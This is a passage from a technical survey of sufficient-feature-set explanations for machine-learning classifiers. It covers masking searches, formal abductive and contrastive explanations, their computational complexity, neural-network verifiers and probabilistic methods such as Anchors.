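The original CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on the selected 5 percent of pixels than on whole photographs. Four people who looked at 100 such images classified 19.2 percent correctly, against 10 percent for guessing. Their accuracy was 40.0 percent with 30 percent of the pixels visible and 68.2 percent with half visible. People classify about 94 percent of the full images correctly. The participants had no practice with masked pictures, and the pixels had been chosen to suit a network. The test therefore shows that the sets look meaningless to people, but it doesn't rule out that someone could learn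 to read them.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks overinterpret their inputs, meaning that they have learned to rely on patterns in the datasets that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Alternatively, the masking may create the effect, because the original networks never trained on photographs with 95 percent of the pixels missing. Backward selection tries about half a million masked versions of each CIFAR-10 photograph and always continues from the one with the highest output, so it may find images that just happen to produce a high output.

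*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) supports the rival reading. In its appendix on overinterpretation, the gradient version of the search looks for pixels that make a vision transformer give a randomly chosen wrong label. For four photographs and five labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel", the search always found a set that gave the wrong label more than 90 percent confidence. If a photograph of something else contains a sufficient set for "shovel", finding a sufficient set for the right label is weak evidence of how the model reached that label. The sample is tiny, but the sets came from photographs that the model classifies normally.

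The CIFAR-10 sets also transferred badly between trained networks. One ResNet18 classified 94.8 percent of its own 5 percent sets correctly, while a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified 25.8 percent of those same sets correctly. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns predict the label and each network learns some of them. The same result would be expected if each network reacted to masked images in its own accidental way.

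Retraining was meant to test whether the patterns in the selected pixels are real or an artifact of one network. New networks trained on only those pixels did almost as well on CIFAR-10 as networks trained on the full images. This rules out the extreme version of the artifact explanation, in which the pixels carry no information about the label, because the new networks would then have learned nothing useful from them.

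This doesn't show that the information was in the pixel colours, though, because the original network chose the pixels after processing the whole photograph, and the choice itself can reveal that network's answer. The results for mixed pairs of networks suggest that this happened, because the new network's accuracy tracked that of the network that had chosen the pixels. A new ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9 percent, better than a ResNet20 does on complete images, while a new ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's choices reached only 92.5 percent, worse than a ResNet18 normally does.

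On ImageNet, selection added much less. New Inception networks reached 64.5 percent accuracy when trained on random pixels and 71.4 percent when trained on selected ones. Counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, random pixels did better, at 85.4 percent against 83.7. Much of the new networks' accuracy reflects how redundant photographs are. So small, meaningless-looking sets of pixels can predict the label, but it remains unproven that the original networks relied on those particular pixels in whole photographs.

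The positions of the pixels are even weaker evidence. On ImageNet they clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as reliance on backgrounds. But the gradient version of the search also produced border-heavy sets on CIFAR-10, where the original version did not. A cluster that the original version produced along the bottom edge for ResNet20 came from how the program broke ties between equally harmless removals. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre.

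### Newer image models

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) tested 15 models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, searching for sets of pixels that preserve each model's predicted class. Their program, ReX, masks combinations of regions, scores each pixel by its part in the combinations that keep the class, and then restores the highest-scoring pixels until the class returns. The sets averaged about 5 percent of the image for the largest recent models and up to 25 percent for the older Inception family. Different models mostly used different pixels. The overlap between the best models of each family was 0.14 to 0.30, where identical sets score 1.

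Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large models' small feature sets may indicate overfitting, but they also treat a small set as a sign that a model performs well on mostly blank images.

Set size also depends heavily on the search. With ReX, Inception v3 needed 24 percent of the image just to keep its class, whereas the gradient search reached 90 percent confidence with 9 percent. The samples differ, and the gradient search covered only confident predictions, but it met a stricter requirement with far fewer pixels. The two studies also got opposite results for misclassified images. In the overinterpretation study, misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified ImageNet images had larger sets, by an average of 2.6 percent of the image. Anyone who wants to flag likely errors by set size would need to establish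 which way the difference goes for their model and search.

### Several minimal sets, and false ones

An input has several minimal sufficient sets whenever different features can substitute for each other. If any five of ten features are enough to preserve the model's output but four are not, the input has 252 minimal sets, and a search for sets with no features in common can return at most two of them.

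Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, study this with small rule-based models whose workings are fully known. One model scores the taste of a beer by finding the sentiment words closest to a word such as "tastes". For "Tastes good, refreshing", the sets {tastes, good} and {tastes, refreshing} each give the full score of 0.6. The search for sufficient input subsets returns only one of them, because both need "tastes" and a word in the first set cannot be used again. Masking either "good" or "refreshing" first leaves the score at 0.6, so tie-breaking determines which of the two words a user sees.

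Minimal sets can also omit features that the model used. Another model adds up sentiment over all aspects of the beer, and its input describes the appearance as "amazing", the smell as "good" and the taste as "bad". The good smell and bad taste cancel out exactly, so {amazing, appearance} preserves the score, even though the model used all three aspects.

A false minimal set passes the test only because masking changed the role of a kept feature. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If the search keeps only "tastes" and the second "amazing", masking removes "smell" and "tastes" becomes the closest aspect. The taste model then gives the same score as before, so the set passes and is minimal, even though the second "amazing" had nothing to do with the taste score in the full review. With a neural network, nobody has the rules to check such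 a set against. Repeating the test with a different replacement rule is a partial safeguard, since a set that passed only because masking changed a feature's role may then fail.

### Shortening prompts and contexts

A search over text can delete words instead of masking them. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a prompt for turning requests for Python programs into numbered constraints and logical formulas. The prompt was few-shot, meaning it included worked examples of the task.

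The search used delta debugging, a method programmers developed to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash. It splits the text into pieces, tests each piece alone and then the text without that piece, keeps any reduction that passes, and uses finer pieces when none does. A reduction passed only if the model's formulas exactly matched those from the full prompt on both test inquiries, and did so again when the test was repeated.

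The worked examples were 1,749 characters long. The search removed an average of 65.3 percent of these characters across six open-weight models and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The share removed ranged from 38.4 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The search most often removed notes explaining how one request related to the next, and most often kept labels such as "P1".

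Passing the test twice didn't guarantee that a shortened prompt was reliable. In ten further runs with the shortened prompts, four of the six models matched the full-prompt results every time at temperature 0, and only three did at temperature 0.5. The shortened prompts were also partly specific to the model. When each was given to the other five models at temperature 0, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output and 8 reproduced the full-prompt result perfectly. Qwen-2.5-32b's prompt worked on none of the other models. The main limitation is that Alfageeh and colleagues preserved the output on only two inquiries, so the deleted text may be needed for others.

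In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They define the minimal context length as the shortest stretch of text, counted back from the end, for which the model's most likely token is the actual next token and its probability is at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, starting from the last 32 tokens and lengthening the context in steps. For sequences of up to 7,000 tokens from long documents, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases.

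This figure covers only cases where the model was correct and confident with the full context, which probably leaves out many of the harder predictions. The test also allows large changes in probability. A model that gives the right token 0.95 with the full text and 0.45 with the short one passes, provided the runner-up has no more than 0.25. Vakilian and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution over possible next tokens, and short contexts passed this stricter test less often. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. With a limit of 0.2, most sequences still needed only a short context, but the majority was smaller. With a limit of 0.1, many sequences, especially the shorter ones, needed nearly all of their text.

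### Completions that the search never tried

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) relies on the usual inference that if masking part of an image leaves the class unchanged, the visible part is sufficient. This holds for the mask used. A 5 percent set on CIFAR-10 keeps about 51 of 1,024 pixels, and the rest can be coloured in more than 10^7,000 ways. The output is known for only two of these, the mask used in the search and the original photograph.

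In the short review, "Superb" was enough at τ = 0.75 with the other three words masked. But filling in those three words differently can give "Superb trailer, dreadful film", which any sensible classifier would call negative. Trying more completions can uncover such failures, but a set that passes a thousand of them may still fail on another.

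## Proving that a set of features is sufficient

A proof of sufficiency covers every completion of the input. It requires the model's exact definition, such as its rules or weights, and a solver, which is a program that either finds a completion that changes the output or proves that none exists.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

As before, S is a guaranteed sufficient set for the input x if

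σ(x′) is true for all x′ such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S.

Here σ is the similarity predicate from the section on thresholds. A smallest set has the fewest features of any guaranteed sufficient set, which is stricter than being subset-minimal. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls the subset-minimal sets abductive explanations and notes that other papers call them "prime implicant explanations" or "sufficient reasons".

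A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features can change the output. Formally, C is contrastive if σ(x′) is false for at least one x′ that differs from x only in C. Minimal sufficient sets explain why the input gets this output, and minimal contrastive sets explain why it doesn't get another.

Take the model f = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1. At the input (1,1,1) it outputs 1.

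| Set | Does keeping it guarantee the output 1? | Can changing only this set give 0? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no, (0,0,0) gives 0 | no |
| {1} | no, (1,0,0) gives 0 | no |
| {2} | no, (0,1,0) gives 0 | no |
| {3} | yes | no |
| {1,2} | yes | no |
| {1,3} | yes | yes, with (0,1,0) |
| {2,3} | yes | yes, with (1,0,0) |
| {1,2,3} | yes | yes, with (0,0,0) |

The minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {3}, and {3} is the smallest. The minimal contrastive sets are {1,3} and {2,3}.

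### Each family determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. Feature 3 alone hits both {1,3} and {2,3}, as do features 1 and 2 together, and {3} and {1,2} are exactly the minimal sufficient sets. In the other direction, a set that hits both {1,2} and {3} must contain feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,3} and {2,3}.

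This holds for every model and input, for the following reasons:

1. S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S can't change the output, so exactly when they don't form a contrastive set.
2. A contrastive set stays contrastive when it gains features. The features outside S are therefore harmless exactly when they don't include a whole minimal contrastive set.
3. That is the case exactly when S contains at least one feature from every minimal contrastive set.

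The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive family, and the minimal sufficient sets are its minimal hitting sets. The same argument works with sufficient and contrastive sets swapped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, derived this result from 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. For the "or" model at (1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2}, and the only minimal contrastive set is {1,2}. For the "and" model at the same input, the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {1} and {2}.

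The duality can also reveal oversights, including one in that paper. Its running example is a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" if the text is long. If the text is short, it predicts "read" when the thread is new. If the text is short and the thread is a follow-up, it predicts "read" only if the user knows the author. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that {length, thread} is the only minimal sufficient set. But the minimal contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}, so {length, author} must also be a minimal sufficient set. The tree confirms this, since it predicts "read" for every short text by a known author.

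For this input, the tree reaches its answer without testing the author. Guaranteed sufficiency therefore identifies features that are enough to determine the output, but the model may not have used them.

A feature is relevant if it is in at least one minimal sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the relevant features are also those in at least one minimal contrastive set, because a minimal hitting set contains no feature that is absent from all the sets it has to hit. In the example, length, thread and author are relevant, and the place where the user reads is irrelevant.

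A feature is logically necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set, which happens exactly when changing it alone can change the output. Only length is necessary here. One-at-a-time removal tests for necessary features and misses other relevant ones, which is why the refusal notice in the first section was blank.

### Remove and verify

The standard algorithm for finding a minimal sufficient set works as follows:

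1. Start with every feature in the set.
2. Drop one feature, so that it may take any allowed value, and ask the solver whether any completion now changes the output.
3. If there is such a completion, restore the feature. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

The order of the features can affect the result, as two runs on (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ show.

| Order | Feature dropped | Features still kept | Completion that gives 0 | Decision |
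|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | none | leave out |
| | 2 | {3} | none | leave out |
| | 3 | none | (0,0,0) | restore |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {1,2} | none | leave out |
| | 2 | {1} | (1,0,0) | restore |
| | 1 | {2} | (0,1,0) | restore |

The first run returns {3} and the second returns {1,2}. Both sets are minimal, but only the first is smallest.

Each feature needs to be tested for removal only once, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the set fails without a feature, it will still fail without that feature after others are removed. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) use the same property to show that a sufficient set is minimal if no single feature can be dropped. The search for sufficient input subsets lacks this assurance.

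For a decision tree, the solver only has to check that the kept features rule out every path that ends in a different class. The features tested on the input's own path always form a sufficient set. But Marques-Silva points out that this path can contain arbitrarily many redundant features, so a decision tree may still need further explanation.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting contrastive sets and computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a smallest sufficient set directly. The search can stop before it has found every contrastive set. In the example, it might start with the empty set, get (0,0,0) as a counterexample and reduce that to the contrastive set {1,3}. If it then tries {1}, the counterexample (1,0,0) yields {2,3}. The smallest set that hits both is {3}, and the solver confirms that it is sufficient.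 No sufficient set can be smaller, since every sufficient set must hit the contrastive sets already found.

The solver proves only how the model behaves, so the model's predictions can still be wrong. If a lender's model rejects everyone with high debt, then high debt is a sufficient set for rejection, even if most of those applicants would have repaid. A mistake in the solver or in the formulas that represent the model can invalidate the proof.

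### Inputs that cannot occur

The condition "for all x′" includes inputs that nobody will ever see, such as a patient record for a pregnant man. The guarantee has to hold for these too, so a sufficient set may need extra features. The obvious remedy is to state which combinations of feature values are possible and require the guarantee only for those.

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, study how sufficient sets change when some inputs are impossible. The "or" model outputs 0 at (0,0). Without constraints, the only sufficient set there is {1,2}, because either feature could switch the output to 1. If the input (1,0) is impossible, x₂ = 0 implies x₁ = 0, so {2} is sufficient. In general, every minimal sufficient set without constraints contains a minimal sufficient set under them, so constraints can shorten an explanation but not lengthen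 it.

Constraints can also add explanations that are unrelated to how the model works. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when x₁ = 0 and ignores x₂. With the same constraint, {2} is a minimal sufficient set at (0,0), because x₂ = 0 still implies x₁ = 0. This is the same as the rent-and-income problem, except that it involves certainty instead of averages. There can be many such sets. If a model uses only its eleventh feature, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are 1, an input of all ones has 252 minimal sets made up of unused features and only one that contains the feature the model uses.

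Cooper and Amgoud solve this by keeping only the explanations that cover the most possible inputs. In the model that ignores x₂, the set {1} covers (0,0) and (0,1), while {2} covers only (0,0), so they discard {2}. In the eleven-feature model, the set containing only the feature the model uses covers every input that the 252 other sets cover, so they keep only that set.

When two features determine each other exactly, their explanations cover the same inputs, so the method still can't tell them apart and may pick the one that the model doesn't use. Comparing coverage also makes the search much harder. Checking only a sample of possible inputs reduces the computation, but explanations of different decisions may then contradict one another.

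Marques-Silva mentions work that infers the constraints from data. But an inferred constraint can exclude inputs that do occur, and the proof doesn't apply to those inputs.

### What makes exact answers expensive

Remove-and-verify needs one query per feature to find a minimal set. Finding a smallest set can be far harder, even for a single decision tree. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of at most k features is sufficient for a tree's output on a given input. Deciding whether such a set exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

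For a neural network, even checking a proposed set is hard, because the check has to cover every completion. The full problem is to decide whether *there is* a small set that keeps the output the same *for all* completions. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. Researchers widely believe that the hardest of them would remain intractable even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

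*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. In the table, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the model's size. A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped, so its "no" answers are quick to check, in this case with a counterexample.

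| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive set | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | fast | Σ2P-complete |

Even an ensemble of only two linear models is hard to explain. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), a computer can list all of a decision tree's minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time, but the tree can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets.

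Even a nearly smallest set can be hard to find. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that for a neural network with n features, getting within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size is Σ2P-hard. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, √n is 28. They also show that finding a smallest set is NP-complete when a fixed value replaces every removed feature, so the problem is also hard for the masking searches of the previous section. All these results concern worst cases, and Marques-Silva stresses that modern solvers often do much better on real models.

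### Is this one feature relevant?

Sometimes a user cares more about one feature than about a complete explanation. In *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give the example of a sensitive feature such as age, gender or ethnic origin, whose presence in an explanation could indicate a breach of regulations.

Logical necessity is easier to test, because it takes a single query to check whether all the other features together are sufficient. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) shows that this check is quick even for a neural network if every feature is binary. The feature being tested has only one other value, so flipping it and running the model again is enough.

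Relevance is harder to decide because a feature may belong to only a few of exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. Deciding it is fast for decision trees, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend this result to trees with numerical features. For monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, finding a minimal sufficient set is fast, but Huang, Cooper and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given feature belongs to any such set is NP-hard.

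For random forests and neural networks, the relevance problem is in Σ2P, and Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva state that it is as hard as any problem in that class. The upper limit is secure, but the hardness claim relies on a 2021 paper, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues report a technical gap in one of its proofs and in similar proofs. They close the gap for finding a smallest sufficient set, but the exact difficulty of the relevance problem is less certain.

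To show that feature t is relevant, it is enough to find a set that is sufficient with t and insufficient without it. The set need not be minimal, because every minimal sufficient set inside it must contain t. For example, the set {1,2} shows that feature 1 is relevant in (x₁ and x₂) or x₃. Each candidate set therefore needs only two checks, instead of one check per feature. An algorithm based on this idea handled much larger random forests than general-purpose solvers could, and was orders of magnitude faster.

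An auditor should treat relevance as a reason to investigate. The author was relevant in the reading example although the tree never tested it, and under constraints even a feature that the model always ignores can be relevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes propose a different notion, usefulness, to determine whether a model ever depends on a feature. A feature is useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input, not necessarily the one under discussion.

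### Neural networks and small neighbourhoods

Programs called verifiers can prove statements about a neural network's output over a whole range of inputs. Their most common use is to rule out adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that get a different class. The question of sufficiency is almost the same, except that the kept features must not change. Most work on neural networks also limits how far the others may change:

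x′ gets the same class as x for all x′ that agree with x on S and lie within distance r of x.

Papers usually write ε for the radius r. With a small radius, the verifier has fewer inputs to cover, and most of them resemble real ones, but the guarantee doesn't apply to inputs further away.

The radius also affects how large the sufficient sets are. If the predicted class is the same everywhere within the radius, the empty set is sufficient and no feature counts as relevant. Zeroing a white pixel or deleting a word usually moves the input far outside the radius, so a set proven sufficient within it can still fail an ordinary retention test.

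Finding a minimal set takes one query per feature, all about the same network and input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats these as a family of queries that differ only in the features they fix. Making the network smaller also saves time.

### Merging neurons

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike and run the queries on the reduced network. This network outputs a range for each class instead of a single number, and each range is wide enough to contain the original network's output. If the predicted class's lowest value is above every other class's highest value, the class can't change in the original network either.

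Their toy network has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes, and it assigns the input (0,1,1) to class 2. Suppose that features 2 and 3 are kept and feature 1 can vary between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons then have the ranges 3–5, 3–5 and 6–7. Merging all three gives one neuron with the range 3–7. (The full method also has to bound the error from merging, which the toy example skips.)

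| Features kept | Neurons merged | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | none | 15–22 | 46–55 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | all three | 12–28 | 31–59 | sufficient |
| 3 | all three | 4–28 | 17–59 | undecided |
| 3 | first two | 8–22 | 37–55 | sufficient |

Overlapping ranges, as in the third row, may mean that the set is insufficient or only that the merged network is too coarse. The algorithm therefore runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there, the algorithm puts the feature back into the set. Otherwise it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

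Given enough time, this procedure returns the same minimal set as the standard one. If it stops early, the set is still sufficient within the radius but may contain unnecessary features. The experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the average time for a complete run and the average number of features left in the set when a time limit is reached.

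| Dataset | Time, original network | Time, with merging | Time limit | Size at limit, original network | Size at limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging saves roughly a third to a half of the time, but explaining one traffic sign still takes almost three hours. The sets are also large. On MNIST, a set of 204 pixels covers about a quarter of the image.

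The same experiments tested sets from two methods that don't use proofs: the search for sufficient input subsets, and Anchors, which samples completions to find features that usually preserve the class. On MNIST, only 22 percent of the sufficient input subsets and 25 percent of the Anchors sets were sufficient throughout the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0 and 3 percent. Neither method aims for this guarantee, so these figures don't measure how well they do what they were designed to do. They do show that passing a sampled or masked test is weak evidence that a set is sufficient in the worst case.

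### Additive models

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so features never interact. The 4-2-1 model from the section on thresholds is a simple additive model. For such models, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, can find a smallest sufficient set, again within a radius:

1. For each feature separately, a verifier bounds how far that feature could push the score towards the other class. It narrows the bounds until it can rank the features.
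2. A binary search finds the shortest list of top-ranked features that is sufficient.

Step 2 finds a smallest sufficient set because the features' effects are additive. If a sufficient set included a weaker feature and left out a stronger one, swapping them would keep the set sufficient, with a larger margin. After the ranking, the number of queries to the full model grows logarithmically with the number of features.

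The comparison below is with remove-and-verify, run both in column order and in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature. Sizes are the average number of features.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Column order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

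A minimal set can evidently be several times larger than necessary. The new method took the longest on HELOC, so it isn't always faster. On Credit, a good order produces sets of almost the same size without the special algorithm.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve from sampled points. Researchers tested whether sampling could replace the proofs by substituting 1,000 evenly spaced samples for each verifier query. This took 5 to 7 seconds and returned smaller feature sets, but only 31 percent of them on Credit and 25 percent on HELOC were provably sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points that is enough to change the class.

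### Additive models with interactions

Additive models lose some accuracy because they can't represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows components that depend on several features at once. It proves that finding a smallest sufficient set then becomes Σ2P-hard again, even if each component uses at most a fixed number of features, and it offers two ways around this.

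Strong sufficiency is stricter than ordinary sufficiency because it lets each component choose its own values for the free features, even if the choices conflict. For example, if one component uses features 1 and 2, another uses features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 is free, the two components may give feature 2 different values.

| Value of feature 2 | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
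| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is always positive, so {1,3} is sufficient for the positive class. It isn't strongly sufficient, because taking the worst value of each of the two components separately gives −4, a total the actual sum can't reach. Chagas and colleagues avoided such impossible totals in their boosted trees. Refaeli and colleagues accept them because doing so lets them analyse each component separately. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

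The second way is to train a model in which few features interact. Components that share features, directly or through a chain of other components, are merged into one. If all the merged components are small, the algorithm returns a smallest sufficient set in the ordinary sense.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular datasets with r = 0.1, using separately trained models. The table shows four of the datasets, with set sizes as a percentage of all features. "Best greedy" is the better average from the two remove-and-verify orders, chosen separately for size and time.

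| Dataset | Strong sufficiency | Best greedy, same model | Few interactions | Best greedy, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7% in 63 s | 45.2% in 2,200 s | 19.5% in 867 s | 23.7% in 1,070 s |
| COMPAS | 50.6% in 26 s | 39.9% in 1,806 s | 19.7% in 40 s | 23.7% in 168 s |
| HELOC | 38.4% in 910 s | 72.0% in 3,596 s | 21.1% in 710 s | 55.2% in 2,991 s |
| California Housing | 19.7% in 72 s | 16.0% in 18 s | 15.7% in 50 s | 15.8% in 10 s |

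Strong sufficiency gave the smallest sets on only four of the nine datasets, so its main advantage is speed. With few interactions, the new method had the smallest sets on all nine, as its guarantee requires, but it was slower than the better greedy search on California Housing and Diabetes. Several average times for the greedy searches are close to 3,600 seconds, which suggests that many of those runs hit a one-hour limit before they finished removing features. Some of the largest gaps in set size may therefore reflect unfinished searches.

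On the Breast Cancer data, the smallest sufficient sets averaged 1.6 percent of the features. The standard version of that dataset has 30 features, so the average is about half a feature, and at least half of the sets must be empty. For patients with an empty set, no change to the inputs within the radius changes the diagnosis. This is useful information about the model's stability, but it doesn't explain which measurements led to the diagnosis.

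### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to produce a set along with each prediction. A second output scores every feature, and those scoring at least 0.5 form the set. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the features outside the set altered. The training objective rewards correct predictions, the same prediction on both passes, and small sets.

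For image models, the alteration is an adversarial attack that searches for the most damaging change within a radius of 0.12. The team then measured how often the sets withstood these attacks.

| Dataset | Average set size | Sets that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

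Producing a set takes a tiny fraction of a second, but these figures are success rates, not guarantees. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples for almost one set in five. The remaining sets may still fail, since an attack can miss a counterexample. In the same experiment, 97.5 percent of Anchors' MNIST sets withstood the attack, whereas a verifier could certify only 25 percent in the study of merged neurons. The two studies used different networks and probably different radii, and some verifiers fail to certify sufficient sets. Even so, a gap that wide is a good reason not to treat withstanding an attack as proof of sufficiency.

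The MNIST sets are also small largely because the radius is small. When the team trained a network to preserve its prediction with all other pixels set to black, the sets grew from 1.4 to 23.7 percent of the image. Preserving the prediction for this single completion required many more pixels than preserving it for every completion within 0.12 of the original.

A network could be trained to propose a sufficient set of features, which a verifier could then certify with a single query, whereas building a minimal set takes one query per feature. The certificate would show that the set is sufficient, but not whether it is minimal. For now this is practical only for small networks, because verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art models, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge in their work on additive models.

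## Sufficiency that holds with high probability

A guaranteed sufficient set has to preserve the output for every completion of the input, however unlikely. This is demanding for images, because altering one small region can often change a classifier's answer. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, point out that a guaranteed set therefore has to cover much of a photograph even if the object in it is small. A probabilistic sufficient set has to preserve the output for only a stated share of completions, so it can be much smaller.

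### How p differs from ε

Let z be a random input from a distribution D. A set S is a probabilistic sufficient set for x at level p if

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ p.

Here f gives the predicted class, and the bar means "given that z agrees with x on S". For a numerical output, the similarity predicate σ(z) replaces f(z) = f(x). Many papers write δ instead of p.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose loan approval takes six conditions to guarantee, including citizenship, account age and time in employment. If the model approves 98 percent of the applicants who match this applicant on just the income and debt conditions, those two features are a sufficient set at p = 0.98.

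The threshold ε limits how far the output may move, and p sets the share of completions that must stay within that limit. In the 4-2-1 model at (1,1,1), suppose each removed feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the share of completions whose output is within ε of the original.

| ε | Only feature 1 kept | Features 1 and 2 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
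| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 alone is sufficient at ε = 3 without exceptions, or at ε = 2 if a quarter of completions may be exceptions.

Sufficiency with high probability differs from requiring a restricted prediction close to f(x), because the restricted prediction is an average over completions. If f(x) is 0.5 and the completions give 0 and 1 equally often, the average equals f(x) although no single completion comes close. The two requirements coincide when the output is always 0 or 1, because the distance between the average and f(x) is then the share of completions that change the output.

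### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for such sets by sampling. An anchor is a rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor might be that the text contains "not" and "bad". To test it, the method keeps those two words and replaces others at random with similar words of the same part of speech.

The rule's precision is the share of these altered texts that the model still calls positive, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that it applies to a random text from D. Among sufficiently precise rules, the aim is to find the one with the highest coverage. The basic search works as follows:

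1. Start with an empty rule, and form every rule that has one more condition.
2. Sample altered inputs for two candidates at a time: the one with the best average precision so far, and the rival whose precision could still turn out highest. Stop when the rival can't be better by more than a small tolerance.
3. Keep the winner, and continue sampling until its precision is clearly above or below 0.95. If it is below, add another condition.

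The guarantee involves two probabilities. Precision is a share of completions, and the confidence level is the probability that random sampling has not led to a wrong verdict. *MAnchors* (2025), which reuses earlier rules to speed up the search, states a requirement for each.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a sampling-based version that might use 500 samples per candidate, and warns that it can miss counterexamples between samples. If all 500 preserve the class, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.6 percent of completions change it.

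### When adding a feature lowers the probability

Wäldchen and colleagues study the exact version of the problem, counting the completions that preserve the output instead of sampling them. Their features are 0 or 1, and all combinations are equally likely. They call a set of features relevant if at least the required share of its completions preserve the output, a meaning unrelated to relevance in the logical sense. In this setting, a rule that fixes k features covers 1/2ᵏ of the inputs, so the anchor with the highest coverage is also the smallest relevant set.

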